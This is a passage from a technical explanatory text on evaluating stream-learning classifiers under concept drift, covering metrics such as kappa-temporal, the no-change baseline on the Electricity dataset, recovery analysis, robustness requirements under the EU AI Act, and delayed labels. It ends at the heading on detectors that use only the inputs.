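Streams limit time and memory, so an accurate model may still be unusable. One measure of resource use is the RAM-hour, one gigabyte of memory used for one hour. A model that occupies two gigabytes for half an hour uses one RAM-hour. Gama and colleagues describe Kirkby's proposal to test algorithms under three memory limits: hundreds of kilobytes for a sensor, tens of megabytes for a handheld computer and several gigabytes for a server. But Souza and colleagues found that very few papers analyse memory use.

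Computing requirements can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (Read, 2018) compared an adaptive random forest of 100 trees with a single model that adjusts its parameters slightly after every example. On electricity prices, the forest reached 86.2% accuracy and the single model 85.9%. The forest took longer to run, in some cases ten times as long or more. Read measured times only on the first 10,000 examples of each stream, in Python, and acknowledges that faster implementations of the forest exist. He adds that the forest's computing requirements are hard to predict, because its trees grow in stable periods and shrink when a detector resets them.

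### Accuracy when one class dominates

If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a rule that calls every payment honest is 99% accurate and catches no fraud. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the accuracy p with the accuracy p_e that would result if the predictions had the same class proportions but no connection with the labels:

κ = (p − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

A perfect model has a kappa of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a kappa of 0. The rule that labels every payment legitimate has p = p_e = 0.99, so its kappa is 0. Suppose another model flags 100 of 10,000 payments and catches 50 of the 100 frauds. It makes 50 false alarms and misses 50 frauds, so it is also 99% accurate. Its chance accuracy is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, which gives a kappa of about 0.49.

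The Ozone results of Gower-Winter and colleagues show the same effect in real data. Always predicting the majority class was 92.3% accurate, with a kappa of 0. A Hoeffding tree had the same accuracy and kappa, which suggests that it hardly ever predicted the rare class. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class, was only 85.7% accurate when combined with ADWIN, but its kappa was 0.25. The highest kappa of all 22 methods, 0.29, came from always predicting the most recent label, regardless of the inputs.

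### Runs of equal labels

The no-change baseline predicts that each example has the same label as the one before it. If labels were independent, it would be right only as often as two random labels agree. In many streams, however, neighbouring examples tend to share a label, which is called temporal dependence. Souza and colleagues compared the baseline with naive Bayes and DDM on three of the most popular real datasets: Electricity (half-hourly prices from New South Wales), Forest Covertype (types of forest on small plots of land in the United States) and Poker-hand (hands of five cards).

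| Stream | No-change baseline | Naive Bayes with DDM |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.33% | 81.23% |
| Forest Covertype | 95.07% | 88.04% |
| Poker-hand | 74.51% | 61.96% |

A model that learned from the inputs and adapted to drift did worse on all three than a rule that does neither.

*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) had already analysed the Electricity case. The label is DOWN for 58% of the examples and UP for the rest, so two independent labels would agree with probability 0.58² + 0.42², or about 51%. The baseline's 85% accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from runs of identical labels, which at that rate last about seven examples, or three and a half hours, on average. The label's definition helps explain these runs. According to de Almeida and colleagues, it records whether the price is above or below its average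 over the past 24 hours, and a price well above that average will usually still be above it half an hour later.

Žliobaitė then considered a worthless drift detector that raises an alarm after each example with probability ρ, regardless of the data. After each alarm, the model starts again and predicts the most common label since then, without using the inputs. With ρ = 0, it never restarts, always predicts DOWN and is right 58% of the time. With ρ = 1, it restarts after every example, which makes it the same as the no-change baseline, and is right 85% of the time. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, accuracy rises with the number of false alarms. If the labels were independent, frequent restarts would bring no such gain.

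Real detectors can benefit in the same way. When a run of DOWN gives way to a run of UP, a model that has been predicting DOWN makes several mistakes in a row. The detector signals drift and resets the model. The new model trains mainly on examples labelled UP, so it predicts UP until the run ends. Accuracy improves even if the relation between inputs and label has not changed. Sliding windows and other frequent updates also benefit from runs, because they keep the model fitted to the most recent labels.

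Žliobaitė counted more than 40 experiments on concept drift that had used Electricity by January 2013. She collected 17 published accuracies. Only six beat the baseline, and the highest came from a test on part of the data. She also ran eleven learning algorithms in MOA, an open-source program for stream learning, and only two beat the baseline. In one of these papers, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) found that drift detection improved two classifiers on Electricity. They left open whether their detector had found abrupt changes or accumulated gradual drift, and said that their model ignored possible autocorrelation. Runs of equal labels could also explain the improvement.

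De Almeida and colleagues tried random restarts with models that do use the inputs. They restarted naive Bayes with a fixed probability after each example. The best probability was 2% on Electricity, 3% on Forest Covertype and 4% on Poker-hand, or one restart every 25 to 50 examples on average. The resulting accuracies were 83.7%, 87.0% and 78.7%. Souza and colleagues' figures for naive Bayes with DDM are lower on Electricity, about a point higher on Forest Covertype and almost 17 points lower on Poker-hand. The comparison somewhat favours random restarts because de Almeida and colleagues chose the probabilities on the test streams. The two studies also used different software. Still, adding a detector to a model is not justified unless it clearly beats random restarts.

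Random restarts also help on STAGGER, where the concept changes and old examples become misleading, so gains from restarts do not prove that a stream is free of drift. The no-change baseline helps to distinguish gains due to drift from gains due to dependence between consecutive labels, since it does badly on STAGGER and well on Electricity. De Almeida and colleagues also measured this dependence directly with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a label carries no information about the next one and 1 when it determines the next one. They found 0.85 for Forest Covertype, 0.70 for Electricity and 0.38 for Poker-hand, but only 0.15 for Airlines, a dataset of flight delays.

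An experiment by Gower-Winter and colleagues also supports this conclusion. They compared an adaptive random forest that learned after every example with one that learned only after every 50. Learning less often lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 81.1% on Electricity, but only from 68.8% to 67.8% on Yoga, a stream where repeating the last label is right less than half the time. Part of any such loss comes from slower learning in general, but that cannot easily explain why accuracy fell about seven times as much on Electricity.

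The dependence in Poker-hand comes from a reordering of the data. Hands dealt from a shuffled deck are independent, and the baseline scores 43% on the original dataset, as expected. On the version from MOA's website, which lists the hands in a different order, it scores 75%. Souza and colleagues could not find out who reordered the data or why.

Controlled permutations would not remove the effect, because they are designed to keep neighbouring examples together. Cutting Electricity into days and rearranging them would separate only one pair of neighbours in 48, and the baseline's accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point. A complete shuffle would lower the accuracy to 51%, but would also destroy any drift.

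Žliobaitė recommends at least reporting the no-change baseline beside every result. Without it, a reader can mistake an ordinary score for evidence of adaptation. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error on the Electricity dataset that settles near 14.6% without visible jumps, and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may be the reason. However, the no-change baseline has almost the same error, 14.67%. The paper's error curve is also cumulative, so after tens of thousands of examples it would look smooth even if the recent error rate fluctuated.

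### Kappa-temporal

Cohen's kappa does not correct for runs, because its chance accuracy depends only on the class proportions. On Electricity, the no-change baseline has a kappa of 0.69 in the results of Gower-Winter and colleagues, the same as the aggregated Mondrian forest. In 2013, Bifet and co-authors proposed kappa-temporal, which puts the baseline's accuracy in place of the chance accuracy:

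κ_temp = (p − p_nochange)/(1 − p_nochange).

The numerator is the model's lead over the baseline, and the denominator is the largest lead possible. A perfect model therefore scores 1, a model level with the baseline scores 0, and a worse model has a negative score. For naive Bayes with DDM on Electricity, the accuracies of Souza and colleagues give

κ_temp = (0.8123 − 0.8533)/(1 − 0.8533) ≈ −0.28.

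The formula equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's error rate to the baseline's, so −0.28 means the model made 28% more errors than the baseline. On Poker-hand the value is −0.49. On Forest Covertype it is −1.43, because the baseline is wrong on only 4.93% of the examples and the model on 11.96%.

Kappa-temporal cannot replace Cohen's kappa. The accuracies and kappas below come from Gower-Winter and colleagues, whose figures for Electricity differ slightly from those of Souza and colleagues. The kappa-temporal values are derived from these accuracies.

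| Method | Electricity: accuracy | κ | κ_temp | Ozone: accuracy | κ | κ_temp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 57.4% | 0.00 | −1.80 | 92.3% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No change | 84.8% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 90.2% | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 82.4% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 89.9% | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 0.76 | 0.23 | 92.3% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

On Ozone, always predicting the majority class gives a kappa-temporal of 0.21, although it never identifies a day with high ozone. The adaptive random forest has the same kappa-temporal and a kappa of only 0.04, so its apparent success comes from the imbalance between the classes. On Electricity, the forest does better than both guessing from the class proportions and repeating the last label, so it must have learned something more.

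Kappa-temporal also accounts for only one kind of dependence, the repetition of the previous label. The Rialto stream comes from photographs of ten buildings in Venice, and each photograph yields one example per building. The same label never occurs twice in a row, so the no-change baseline scores 0.0% and kappa-temporal equals plain accuracy. Even random guessing would score 0.10. If the buildings always come in the same order, a rule based on that order could be right every time without using the images, and neither kappa would reveal this.

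Souza and colleagues object that the measure adjusts the score but leaves the underlying problem in place. A method can still succeed on the stream by following recent labels, so a good value does not prove that the method generalises or adapts to drift. The measure is also unfair to methods that work without true labels, because it compares them with a rule that receives the correct label after every example. For example, a model that had to classify a month of payments before learning which were fraudulent could not use that rule, because it would not yet know the previous payment's label.

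### Should such streams count as time series?

Read, by contrast, treats temporal dependence as part of the problem a model should solve, and argues that every stream with drift has it. His proof uses the unobserved concept C_t in force at time t. If the concept changes once, from 0 to 1, and does not change back, then C_t cannot be 0 when C_(t−1) is 1, so concepts at neighbouring times depend on each other. Each example gives some information about the current concept, and therefore about the examples around it, so examples that would be independent if the concept were known become dependent when it is hidden. Read argues that even in a long stable period after the change, the effects of a single abrupt drift can persist in the model's errors over many examples, because the model does not know when the change happened.

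The proof shows that the dependence exists, but the dependence may be small. Suppose fraud makes up 1% of payments in the first half of a stream and 10% in the second, and payments are otherwise independent. Two neighbouring payments then share a label 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for two payments drawn at random from the whole stream. The correlation between neighbouring labels is about 0.04, compared with about 0.70 in Electricity. The hidden concept alone can therefore produce very little dependence, even when fraud becomes ten times as common. In Electricity, the no-change baseline mostly exploits a direct link between one price and the next.

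Read concludes that a model should track a moving concept and not wait for an alarm. He uses stochastic gradient descent, which after each example moves the model's parameters θ a small step in the direction that reduces the latest error E:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − λ∇E_t.

The step size λ must stay well above zero. Engineers often let it shrink when they train on a fixed dataset, but in a stream the model would then react ever more slowly and eventually remain fitted to an old concept. Read argues that resetting a model after an alarm removes errors due to the old concept but adds errors due to the small amount of new data. Large ensembles reduce these additional errors but take more and more computing time. On an artificial stream whose class boundary rotated continuously, a nearest-neighbour method with an adjustable memory reached 96.0% accuracy, gradient descent 95.1% and the adaptive random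 forest 93.6%.

Read's results on real data provide weaker support. On Electricity, gradient descent beat the no-change baseline of Souza and colleagues by about half a percentage point. On Forest Covertype, his three main methods reached between 92.6% and 93.9%, all below the baseline's 95.07%. His models track changes in the relation between inputs and label, but they don't take the previous label as an input. Including it would be a more direct way to treat these streams as time series.

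Whether a model should use the previous label depends on whether that label will be available and equally informative in use. For Electricity it may well be, since traders know the last half-hour's price. Ignoring it would then waste useful information, and the no-change rule is a serious competitor. In Forest Covertype, the runs of identical labels reflect the order in which someone listed the plots. A different order would produce different runs, so the previous label may be less informative in use. In PKLot, a dataset of parking spaces that a model must classify as occupied or vacant, de Almeida and colleagues measured a Cramér's V of 1.0, so the last label predicts the next almost perfectly. That label would not be available in a real car park, because nobody checks each space before the model classifies the next one.

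## Why is a test of adaptation a test of robustness?

A prequential test measures how accurate a model is while its data change. Whether it also measures robustness depends on the meaning of the word. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk management framework now under revision, a system counts as robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The argument from this definition to a test of adaptation runs as follows:

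1. A robust system maintains its performance when circumstances vary.
2. On a data stream, circumstances vary while the system is in use.
3. The system in use is a model together with a rule for updating it.
4. A test of robustness must therefore run the model and its update rule together through changes over time.

The premise about the update rule departs most from common practice. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act regulates whole AI systems, while machine learning research often concentrates on models. Suppose two banks install the same fraud model in January, and only one retrains it every week. By June they are running different models, but a test of the January model would give both banks the same result.

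The argument is weakest at the word "maintain", because a system that falls to 50% accuracy and then recovers has not maintained its performance. NIST has a separate term, resilience, for the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and describes it only as related to robustness. The EU's AI Act instead treats resilience as part of robustness, since its paragraph on robustness calls for systems that are resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. In practice, "robustness" can mean either maintaining performance or recovering it, and a test of adaptation bears on each differently.

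### Invariance and recovery

One form of robustness is invariance, where a fixed model stays accurate when its data shift. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images look different, but what counts as a broken bone has not changed, so a single rule could in principle work for both machines.

Under real drift, the right answers themselves change, and there may be no fixed model that stays accurate. Suppose every label in a two-class problem is reversed. A fixed model that was 99% accurate is now 1% accurate, and a fixed model keeps the same accuracy only if it was right half the time. A system can therefore remain accurate through such a change only by adapting.

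A fixed shifted test set measures invariance. The evaluator trains a model, freezes it and tests it on data from after a change. If a hospital replaces an imaging machine, for example, the result shows how much accuracy the model would lose on the day of the switch. It cannot show how many images an updating model would need to regain that accuracy, whether its drift detector would raise false alarms in months when the data didn't change, or whether it could still read the old machine's images if the new one broke down.

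A test on a stream measures part of what a fixed test set measures. Immediately after an abrupt drift, an adaptive model has not yet learned anything from the new concept, so its expected accuracy is the same as that of a frozen copy, which receives no updates. Accuracy on its first predictions therefore measures invariance, and accuracy on later ones increasingly measures adaptation. Evaluators can run a frozen copy on the same stream to see how much the updates contribute.

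### Why mean accuracy is not enough

Mean accuracy can hide a severe failure. A model that is 90% accurate, but falls to 50% for 500 of 10,000 payments, has the same mean accuracy, 88%, as a model that stays at 88% throughout. On those 500 payments, the first model makes 250 errors and the second makes 60.

Three further measures distinguish such models. The depth of fall is the accuracy before the drift minus the lowest accuracy after it. The time to recovery is the number of examples from the start of the drift until accuracy returns to a chosen level. Worst-window accuracy is the lowest accuracy over any w consecutive examples. The table assumes that errors arrive exactly at the expected rate.

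| Model, over 10,000 examples | Mean accuracy | Depth of fall | Time to recovery | Worst window of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% throughout | 88% | 0 points | none needed | 88% |
| 90%, but 50% for 500 examples | 88% | 40 points | 500 | 50% |
| 90%, but 86% for 5,000 examples | 88% | 4 points | 5,000 | 86% |

If every error costs the same, all three models cost the bank the same on this stream, because their mean accuracy is the same. But the mean depends on how often the stream drifts. If the second model's drop to 50% for 500 examples occurs once in every 1,000 examples, its mean accuracy is 70%. If it occurs once in every 100,000, the mean is 89.8%. The depth and length of the drop describe the model's response to a single drift, so the bank can combine them with its own estimate of how often drift occurs. It should prefer the second model to the steady one if such drifts are more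 than 10,000 examples apart.

Errors that occur close together may also do more harm than the same number spread out, for instance if the bank's staff can handle only a limited number of complaints a day.

Worst-window accuracy depends on the window length. The second model's worst window is 70% accurate with windows of 1,000 examples and 86% with windows of 5,000, because longer windows average out a brief drop. In very short windows, accuracy is so noisy that even a steady model's worst window will be far below 88% by chance. The evaluator should therefore fix the window length before seeing the results.

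### Recovery analysis

Measuring time to recovery also requires a reference level. If the task has become harder, as in the earlier example of rising fraud, even a perfectly adapted model will never regain its old accuracy. *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, by Shaker and Hüllermeier, addresses both this problem and the fact that nobody usually knows whether or when a real stream drifted.

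They run the same learning algorithm on three streams in parallel. Streams A and B each contain one concept, with the examples in random order. Stream C begins as A and ends as B. At time t, it takes its next example from A with probability

λ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(4(t − t_0)/w)),

and otherwise from B. The midpoint of the drift is t_0, and w sets its length. Accuracy on A gives the level before the drift. Accuracy on B gives the level that the learner could have reached if it had seen only the new concept, so a learner that reaches it on C has recovered fully.

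Shaker and Hüllermeier summarise the curves in two numbers. Duration is the share of the stream that passes from when accuracy on C drops below 95% of accuracy on A until it recovers to 95% of accuracy on B. Maximum performance loss is the largest relative shortfall of C against the lower of the other two curves. If a learner reaches 90% on A and 80% on B, and falls to 60% on C, its maximum loss is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%, and it counts as recovered when its accuracy on C returns to 76%, which is 95% of 80%.

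They mostly used an ordinary dataset as A and altered its labels to make B. In Mushroom, for example, they swapped "edible" and "poisonous", and in Letter they shifted every label forward by one letter. They tested six learners at three speeds of drift. The results below compare IBLStreams, which stores examples and predicts from the most similar ones, with the Hoeffding adaptive tree.

| Dataset | Examples | Classes | IBLStreams | Hoeffding adaptive tree |
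|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees (artificial) | 125,000 | 2 | recovers | recovers after a marked fall |
| Letter | 20,000 | 26 | recovers | does not fully recover |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 2 | recovers quickly | recovers quickly after a drastic fall |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 5 | recovers | stays very low |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 2 | recovers after a marked fall | never recovers |

Shaker and Hüllermeier's explanation is that deleting outdated examples is simpler than rebuilding a tree, which needs more data, especially when there are many classes. This is plausible, but the comparison favours IBLStreams because reversing or shifting all the labels makes every stored example misleading. A learner that can discard examples quickly then has an advantage it might not have after a partial change. Shaker and Hüllermeier also developed IBLStreams. They describe the study as neither complete nor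 fully conclusive, and present it mainly as a demonstration of the method.

Recovery can also depend on the direction of the drift. On an artificial task with numerical targets, FLEXFIS, a learner that combines overlapping if-then rules, recovered when the target changed from a difficult function to an easier one, but not when the change was reversed. The recovery time measured on one drift may therefore be a poor predictor of recovery even from the reverse drift.

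No learner could avoid some drops in accuracy, either. Halfway through a gradual drift on Mushroom, each mushroom is as likely to carry its original label as the reversed one, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 50% at that point. In the slowest setting, where w is about 24% of the stream, the formula for λ implies that even the best possible classifier is below the 95% mark for about 35% of the stream.

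Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore calculate a reference curve for the drift period. If a learner reaches accuracy α on A and β on B, then the better of its two final models would achieve at least

max{λ(t)α, (1 − λ(t))β}

on the mixture. This is a cautious estimate, because it assumes that each model is wrong on every example from the other concept. On the artificial trees, all the learners appeared to stay above the curve, whereas IBLStreams fell below it on the breast cancer data. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, also warns that the data themselves can influence recovery measures, which makes them an unreliable guide to the quality of a drift detector. They are better suited to comparing whole systems on the same drift.

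### Objections to the argument

A high prequential score may have nothing to do with adaptation, since on streams such as Electricity a model can benefit from runs of equal labels. This problem affects particular streams and scores, and an evaluator can address it. Recovery analysis removes the runs by putting A and B in random order. On a recorded stream, the no-change baseline shows how much of the score the runs could explain. But a good average on a recorded stream with no known drift is still weak evidence of robustness.

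A more basic objection is that adaptation and invariance are different abilities, so a test of one cannot establish the other. They are different, and in some uses only invariance helps. If a diagnostic model misreads fifty scans before it recovers, its recovery does not help those fifty patients. NIST's account of robustness also includes minimising potential harm to people when a system operates in an unexpected setting. Tests should therefore set separate limits on how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover, so that a fast recovery cannot make up for an unacceptable fall. With such limits, a test of adaptation is a necessary but not sufficient test of robustness for systems that learn in use.

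Updating also brings failures that a frozen model cannot have, such as forgetting. Komorniczak cites research in which rebuilding a model too often made it lose important knowledge, and therefore accuracy, even though the detector had recognised the drift correctly. A stream that changes only once, from concept A to concept B, cannot reveal this loss, so the evaluator has to bring A back and measure recovery again.

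An adaptive model can also fail by learning from corrupted data. In the earlier fraud example, 500 of the 950 payments with a suspicious pattern were fraudulent, so the best rule was to stop them all. If fraudsters add 51 harmless purchases with the same pattern, the share of fraud drops just below half. A model that learns from these purchases would let every such payment through, while a frozen model would continue to stop them. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe adversaries who know that a model adapts and change their behaviour accordingly.

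Feedback loops are harder to test. A film recommender changes what people watch, and what they watch becomes its next training data. Žliobaitė and colleagues warn that an adaptive system's own adaptations bias the data it collects, for example when a recommender makes popular items even more popular. Evaluation on such data is especially risky. A recorded stream cannot reveal the loop because its contents stay the same whatever the model predicts. Testing for the loop requires either a simulation that responds to the model or a live trial, and Žliobaitė and colleagues call for methods of online evaluation.

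All these failures come from the update rule, which supports the premise that a test must include it. They also show that a single pass through clean, recorded data can establish little. An update rule is worth having only if its gains over a frozen copy of the model after drift exceed its losses from forgetting, corruption and feedback.

### What the law asks of systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of these failures in high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

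Developers of systems that keep learning after they go on the market must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loop with suitable countermeasures. For example, a bank's credit model could create a feedback loop by refusing most applicants from one district, because it would then receive almost no repayment records that might correct it.

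The article also requires measures against data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data, where appropriate. Nolte and colleagues explain that under the Act, robustness covers unintentional causes and cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. The 51 harmless purchases would therefore fall under cybersecurity and a faulty sensor under robustness, although both could make an update rule err in the same way.

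Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent" performance, so it is unclear whether a system that falls to 50% accuracy for 500 decisions and then recovers would comply. The article calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. One way to make the requirement precise would be to limit how far accuracy may fall and how long it may take to recover.

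These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

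In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make to the software, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, provided it follows the plan. The FDA therefore reviews how the model will change as well as the model itself. Such a plan suits periodic retraining, because the manufacturer can test each new version before release. It is harder to apply to a model that learns from every example, because each version makes only one prediction before the next replaces it.

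## What if the true labels come late or never?

In most stream experiments, the model learns the true label of each example before it has to classify the next one. Few applications work this way. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, mention card fraud that a bank confirms only after weeks, diagnoses that wait for laboratory results, and loans that default months after the decision to lend. The label delay is the time between a prediction and when its true label arrives. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank that refuses a loan will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

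Late labels limit how well a model can adapt, whatever window it uses. In the earlier example, the share of fraud among certain payments rose by one percentage point every 100 payments, and a window of about 260 payments gave the best estimate. If labels arrive d payments late, the average over a window of w payments lags behind the true share by r(d + w/2), where r is the rise per payment. With a delay of 1,000 payments, the best window shrinks to about 90, because a longer one would add to an already large lag. Even then, the estimate is more than ten percentage points too low.

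When drift recurs, updating a model on late labels can be worse than not updating it. Suppose two opposite concepts alternate every six weeks, and labels also take six weeks to arrive. A model that trains only on the newest labels always learns the concept that no longer applies, so it is always wrong, while a model trained on one concept and never updated would be right half the time.

Detectors that monitor errors also have to wait for labels. DDM needed about 105 examples to signal a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30%. If labels arrived 1,000 examples late, it would need about 1,105. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts*, a study of financial systems, points out that earlier research on retraining schedules and drift detectors had ignored such delays.

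### Which prediction to score

By the time a late label arrives, the model has usually changed, so the evaluator has to decide which prediction to score. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) uses the prediction made when the example arrived. The evaluator keeps that prediction in a queue until the label comes, and only then trains the model on the example. The evaluator could instead score a new prediction that the current model makes just before the label is revealed.

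In *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020) compared seven methods on what they call the initial and the final prediction. They adapted the Electricity dataset to forecast price changes at least 24 hours ahead. Forest Covertype has no natural delay, so they delayed each label by 1,000 examples.

| Method | Electricity: initial | Electricity: final | Covertype: initial | Covertype: final |
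|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.8% | 85.4% | 34.2% | 70.5% |
| Majority class | 57.5% | 57.6% | 31.2% | 39.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 71.6% | 52.8% | 79.9% |
| Hoeffding tree | 56.9% | 61.6% | 53.4% | 70.9% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 59.5% | 65.0% | 53.5% | 73.1% |
| Adaptive random forest | 57.0% | 68.3% | 51.1% | 80.9% |

On Electricity, the no-change baseline has the highest final accuracy and the lowest initial accuracy. Its final prediction, made just before the label arrives, repeats a label that is half an hour old. Its initial prediction, made when the forecast is due, repeats a label at least a day older than the price change being predicted, and is no better than a coin toss. Only two of the five learning methods have higher initial accuracy than always predicting the most common class, and the adaptive random forest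 is not one of them. On Forest Covertype, the adaptive random forest has the best final accuracy of all seven methods but the worst initial accuracy of the five that learn. Naive Bayes, the simplest of the five, has the highest initial accuracy by more than seven points.

A trader who has to bid a day ahead can use only the initial prediction, so the final ranking is misleading for that purpose. Runs of equal labels explain only part of the gap between initial and final accuracy. On LED, an artificial stream with three abrupt drifts, the no-change baseline is right about 10% of the time on either measure, yet the Hoeffding tree improves from 59.6% to 66.3% while it waits for the true labels, so it must have learned from the labels of other examples. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) reports that the gap is usually larger on streams with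 drift. It therefore warns about methods that pay an expert to label selected examples. If an experiment ignores the time the expert takes, the model appears to adapt faster than it could in practice.

Some applications also use the predictions made in between. A display at a bus stop shows the current forecast until the bus arrives, and every forecast matters equally to the people waiting. An investor who wants to predict bankruptcies cares more about the early ones. For such cases, Grzenda and colleagues divide the waiting time into B equal parts and combine the accuracies Λ_b into a weighted average,

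Ψ = Σ Λ_b α^(−b/B) / Σ α^(−b/B), summed over b = 0, …, B,

where b = 0 stands for the initial prediction. With α = 1 all parts count equally, and with α = 2 the initial prediction counts twice as much as the last part. On Electricity, nearest neighbours scores 63.0% with α = 2, less than its initial accuracy of 64.4%. Prices follow daily and weekly cycles, so the newest examples in the method's window may come from the wrong time of day, and updating the forecast can make it worse.

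Repeated predictions are of no use when the first one triggers the decision. A bank cannot keep reclassifying a payment it has already let through, so *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) focuses on the first prediction.

### When decisions determine which labels arrive

If the delay and the choice of labelled examples are independent of both the model and the label, the measured score is out of date but not biased. Prati and de Faria show that it becomes biased when the model's decisions determine which labels arrive. The earlier model flagged 100 of 10,000 payments and caught 50 of the 100 frauds. If the bank blocks every flagged payment and never learns which were fraudulent, only the other 9,900 payments are labelled, and 50 of those are fraudulent. On these data the model is 99.5% accurate but appears to have caught none of the fraud, when it actually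 caught half.

A similar bias arises when one class takes longer to confirm. Suppose customers report fraud within ten days, but the bank counts a payment as legitimate only after 60 days without a complaint. Every labelled payment from the past month is then a fraud, and a model trained on only those payments would classify every payment as fraudulent.

Rare classes also require a longer window. To have at least a 95% chance of containing one labelled fraud, a window must satisfy

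W ≥ d + ln(20)/(−ln(1 − pb)),

where p is the share of fraud and b is the proportion of payments that ever receive a label, chosen at random. With fraud at 1% and immediate labels for all payments, 299 payments are enough. With labels 5,000 payments late, the window must hold 5,299, and if only one payment in ten receives a label, it must hold 7,995. By then, much of the window may describe an old concept.

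Prati and de Faria propose using estimates in place of missing labels. Until its label arrives, a payment with a 70% chance of fraud counts as 0.7 of a fraud and 0.3 of an honest payment. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so about 70% of the payments given a 70% chance must be fraudulent. The bank can check this only on payments whose labels it already has, so after real drift the estimates stay wrong until new labels arrive. It can't check blocked payments at all unless it lets a random few through, accepting some fraud. In experiments on real data with simulated delays and blocking, the correction recovered recall (the share of frauds caught) in some settings. It helped only partly with precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

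### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Without any labels, some drifts are impossible to detect. Suppose the news reader from the first section receives equal numbers of articles on dwelling houses and on holiday homes. She finds 95% of the articles on dwelling houses relevant, and 5% of those on holiday homes. A model that marks only the articles on dwelling houses as relevant is 95% accurate. After she buys a house, these percentages swap, and the model's accuracy falls to 5%.

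The same articles keep arriving in the same proportions, so P(X) has not changed. The model's predictions and its confidence in them depend only on the inputs, so they have not changed either. A detector that uses only this information is therefore exactly as likely to detect the drift as it is to raise a false alarm in a stable stream, however large the drift is and however long the detector waits.

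Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, analysed the conditions under which change can be detected before labels arrive. Souza and colleagues use this work to reject a claim that real drift is among the easier kinds to handle when the input distribution stays the same. Detecting such drift without labels requires a further assumption about how the stream changes.

One such assumption is that only the class proportions move. In the earlier fraud table, 50% of frauds and 5% of honest payments were first purchases from an unfamiliar shop. If these two figures are fixed and a share q of all payments shows the pattern, the share of fraud must be

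π = (q − 0.05)/0.45.

When the pattern rises from 5.45% to 9.5% of payments, the bank can infer without any labels that fraud has risen from 1% to 10%, assuming the pattern is still as common as before among fraudulent payments and among honest ones. But the same rise would occur if fraud stayed at 1% and honest customers tried unfamiliar shops in about 9% of their payments instead of 5%. The unlabelled data fit both explanations equally well, so the bank's conclusion depends on that assumption.

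A model can also trace a drift more easily when the inputs move in small steps. Souza and colleagues describe two classes that move through the input space until they have roughly swapped places. Comparing only the first and last windows shows almost no change, but the windows in between show the movement. Suppose the examples form two clusters on opposite sides of a circle, and both travel around it in the same direction. If they turn by less than 90 degrees between two windows, each cluster stays closer to its own previous position than to the other's, so a model can carry the labels forward. With a larger turn, the model will swap the labels, and it can't detect the mistake from the inputs alone.

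COMPOSE and SCARGC are methods for incremental drift of this kind in streams where no further labels arrive. They depend on an unbroken record, which real data may lack. For example, Souza and colleagues describe a trap that identifies mosquitoes by their flight. One species, *Culex quinquefasciatus*, stops flying at dawn and starts again at dusk. The weather changes in between, so the first insects of the evening may fly quite differently from the last ones of the morning.

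A third assumption is that the stream only returns to known concepts. Engineers can then train a classifier for each concept in advance, on labelled data, and use the unlabelled inputs to choose which classifier to apply. This works only if the concepts differ in P(X), as they might if temperature affected how all the insects fly.

### Detectors that use only the inputs

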